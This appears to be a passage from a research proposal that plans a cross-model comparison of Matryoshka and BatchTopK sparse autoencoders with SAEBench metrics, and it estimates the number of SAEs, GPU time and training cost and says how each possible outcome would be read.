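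The SAEs would need the same training text, number of tokens and sparsity targets on every model. Karvonen and colleagues did this for two models. They also rescaled each model's activations to a standard size during training, so that settings such as the learning rate would carry over better between layers and models. All three varieties let researchers set L0 directly, so they can compare SAEs of equal sparsity.

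Before scoring any SAE, the researchers should check that each model represents the concepts in the test, for example by requiring a minimum accuracy from the direct classifier in SCR. Otherwise, if SAEs show no lead on one model, it would be unclear whether the SAEs failed or the model doesn't represent the concepts, as on Pythia-160M.

| Stage | SAEs |
|---|---|
| Tuning: 3 varieties × 10 settings × 2 models | 60 |
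| Scoring: 3 varieties × 3 sparsities × 3 random starts × 5 models | 135 |
| Total | 195 |

The 195 SAEs are fewer than the 252 in SAEBench's own suite. By SAEBench's published running times, six of its eight metrics together take 55 minutes per SAE, plus a one-time preparation of 75 minutes per model. The other two, RAVEL and unlearning, are left out because they are hard to carry over to new models. Scoring all 195 SAEs would take about 188 hours, or eight days, on one consumer graphics card.

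Training would add roughly $80, based on Karvonen's price estimate, scaled up to 500 million tokens per SAE. These figures are for SAEs with 16,000 latents, but the Matryoshka lead was clearest at 65,000. If running time and training cost both grew in proportion to width, the experiment at that width would take about a month on one GPU, and training would cost around $325. Testing a second layer in each of the five scoring models would add 135 SAEs.

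If Matryoshka SAEs beat BatchTopK on all five unseen models, the result would be unlikely to be due to chance, which would produce it only 1 time in 32. If the lead varied much more between models than between random starts, the interaction between variety and model would be real, and users would need to know which kinds of model it favors. If the lead appeared only on the two tuning models, the researchers could retune all three varieties with equal effort on one of the unseen models, then score newly trained SAEs there. If the lead returned, the original settings had failed to carry over. Otherwise, the variety probably has little advantage on that model.
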